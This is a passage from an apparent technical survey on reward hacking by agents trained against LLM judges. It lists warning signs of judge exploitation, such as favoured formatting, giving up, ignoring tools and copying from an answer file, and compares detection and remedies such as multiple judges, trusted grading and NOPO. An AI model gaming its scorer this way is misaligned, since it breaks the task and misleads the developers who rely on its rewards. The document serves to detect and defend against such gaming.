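| The judge's score jumps within a few hundred steps | The agent has found a style that the judge accepts | Attempts from just before and after the jump |
| Reward rises while an independent score stays flat | The agent is learning to satisfy the scorer | A new sample of rewarded attempts |
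| Answers become much longer, more formatted or nearly empty | The judge favours that form, or accepts answers with no content | The same answers with the formatting changed |
| Fewer attempts end in an answer, but their accuracy holds | Giving up costs the agent no more than a wrong answer | Unfinished attempts, and a small penalty for them |
| Nearly every attempt earns full reward | The agent has mastered the questions, or every answer contains something the scorer always accepts | A trusted grade for some of them |
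| The agent stops using some of its tools | It may be ignoring evidence | Whether its answer changes when a tool returns nonsense |

The evidence for the fourth and sixth signs comes from search agents, in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* and work by Ma and colleagues. The evidence for the other signs comes mostly from models that answer without browsing.

None of these signs proves exploitation, since answers may get longer because the agent has learned to include useful detail, and a narrow choice of tools may suit the questions. Shi and colleagues also distinguish a scorer that is easy to game from an agent that cheats. Developers can confuse the two, but a scorer may be easy to game even though no agent has gamed it, and an agent may copy from an answer file even though the scorer is sound. Only the record of the attempt, such as a step that opens the file, shows that the agent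 cheated.

Language models can help read the records. Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent that had not been told about the judge flagged all six runs in which a model had learned to exploit a planted bias. In a test on coding agents, another detector did better when it compared ten attempts at once, but it still missed most of the subtler cheating.

### Searching for the reference answer

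For short answers, a few lines of code can give an early warning of false positives by checking whether each response the judge accepted contains the reference answer or its main words. A response that contains neither may have been accepted wrongly.

This search exposed the model in *When the Judge Gets Played* that had learned GPT-4o's preferred formatting. Another model in the project didn't exploit the judge, but two of the six responses GPT-4o accepted from it also lacked the reference. A developer should therefore compare the share of accepted responses that lack the reference with the share at the start of the run.

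The search also makes many mistakes. It would flag "Autocrat" when the reference is "one person", and it would miss an answer that lists Carrow Light along with Pell Light. It is best used to choose which responses people read first. It is also worth running on rejected responses, because a rejected response that contains the reference may be a false negative.

### Using several judges

Wrong reference answers themselves need correcting, and a developer can start with the worst cases. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding study that examined 16 attempts per task to find tests that accepted wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives.

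Asking for several verdicts is an obvious way to address a judge's own errors. *ZeroGUI* (2025) tests this while training an agent that operates desktop programs, including a browser. The judge read each attempt four times, and the attempt earned a reward only if all four verdicts were positive. The researchers measured precision and recall on hand-labelled attempts, then trained a separate agent with each version of the judge.

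| What the judge saw | Precision | Recall | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's messages | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, with four votes | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

Voting removed about 40% of the false positives but also 17% of the correct rewards. The agent's success rate rose by 1.6 points, a modest gain, since scores in the main experiments varied by up to about a point between tests. Leaving out the agent's messages raised the success rate by the same amount at no extra cost.

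Four readings by one judge can't correct a mistake that it makes every time. A panel of different judges might, but their mistakes overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation φ, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions, since the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people who often disagreed.

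Choosing less similar judges helps because their errors are less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies on a preference test, compared with 0.07 for pairs of a leading model and an open-weight model. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. Gupta and Joshi found no study that used such a panel as a training reward.

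### Grading some steps with a trusted scorer

Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on some training steps and a flawed one on the rest. The models usually kept producing the word that fooled the flawed checker. Once every attempt contained that word, the models improved only on the steps that the perfect checker graded. When it graded one step in ten, the other nine were mostly wasted, which would lose a lot of time for an agent that takes a quarter of an hour to generate each batch of attempts.

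Browsing agents have no perfect checker, so the trusted grades would have to come from people or a stronger judge. Nobody has tested whether better but still imperfect grades would prevent a collapse.

### Learning only from reliable rejections

A scorer's rejections may be much more reliable than its acceptances. For example, a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for such scorers, called NOPO, which makes rejected attempts less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones.

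If the scorer accepts c of the G attempts in a group, each rejected attempt adds a term to the loss in proportion to:

(c/G) × (2/β) × log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

π is the probability that the current model assigns to the attempt, and π₀ is the probability that a fixed comparison model assigns to it. Training reduces this loss by lowering π, and the updates shrink once π is well below π₀, at a rate controlled by β. The factor c/G limits the update when the scorer accepts few alternatives to the rejected attempts. If the scorer accepts two of eight attempts, the factor is 0.25, and if it accepts none, the group has no effect.

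Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on programming, logic and mathematics. The table shows the share of programming problems that the 4-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt, and the share it solved at least once in 512 attempts.

| Training method | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 512 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 51.1% | 26.0% | 42.3% |
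| GRPO | 37.2% | 48.5% | 29.4% | 41.7% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 67.0% | 25.3% | 50.9% |

NOPO helped the model find solutions to more problems, but it barely changed the success rate of a single attempt. GRPO improved that rate much more, even though it rewarded programs that had passed incomplete tests. A browsing agent asked to book a table usually gets one attempt, so NOPO's advantage may be of little use unless something else can pick out the good attempts.

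The method also depends on how many failures the scorer catches. In mathematics, Xu and colleagues had the model check its own answers. At least 95% of its rejections were correct, but it caught only 9% to 13% of wrong answers. With the 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO did slightly better than NOPO.

NOPO looks suitable for the scorer in the worked audit, where 96% of rejections are right and the scorer catches 96% of failures. But it would discourage about 16% of correct attempts. It would never discourage the 30 wrong attempts that the scorer accepted, and attempts like these could become more common as rejected ones lose probability. Code that rejects an attempt for an empty basket or a wrong travel date would be a better fit, and a judge like the Universal Verifier, which rejects about a third of successes, would be a worse one. Nobody has tried NOPO on browsing agents.

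### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Tested in training | Evidence | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing data | Yes, in mathematics; on search agents only together with a difficulty filter | The only remedy that worked against wrong references | Checking references, mostly before training | The judge's own errors |
| Rule first, judge second | Yes, mostly in mathematics | Gains of about 2 to 3 points | 6% to 26% more training time | The judge's false positives |
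| Several verdicts | One judge voting four times, on a desktop agent; no mixed panels | Gain of 1.6 points | One call for each verdict | Mistakes that the judges share |
| Occasional trusted grading | Yes, in arithmetic | Largely prevents plateaus; collapse needs much more | Trusted grades on 10% to 50% of steps | The exploit usually remains |
| NOPO | Yes, in code, logic and mathematics | More problems solved over many attempts | Comparison with a fixed model | Little gain on a single attempt |

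A developer can combine several of these checks with a retrained judge or a correction for known error rates. However, Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, and each covered only one task or a few models. They found no remedy that works against all three problems: random errors, wrong references and exploitation.

### Matching the scorer to the task

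The first check in each row is a quick test for the most likely problem, to run before a full audit.

| Task | Scorer | Main risk | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer that stays the same | Exact match, then a judge with a reference | A wrong or incomplete reference | Search accepted answers for the reference |
| Several valid answers | Item-by-item comparison with all stored answers | Lists of guesses | Add a wrong item to a correct list |
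| Answer that changes over time | Judge with a dated reference | An old answer that the judge still accepts | Look up a sample of references again |
| Task on a hosted copy of a website | Code that checks the site's state | Failures that the code doesn't look for | Change one important detail of a correct result |
| Task on a live website | Judge that sees actions and screenshots | Unfinished tasks that the agent calls complete | Read attempts that claim success |
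| Research report | Rubric judge with citation checks | Rewards for length or style | Reformat a report and score it again |
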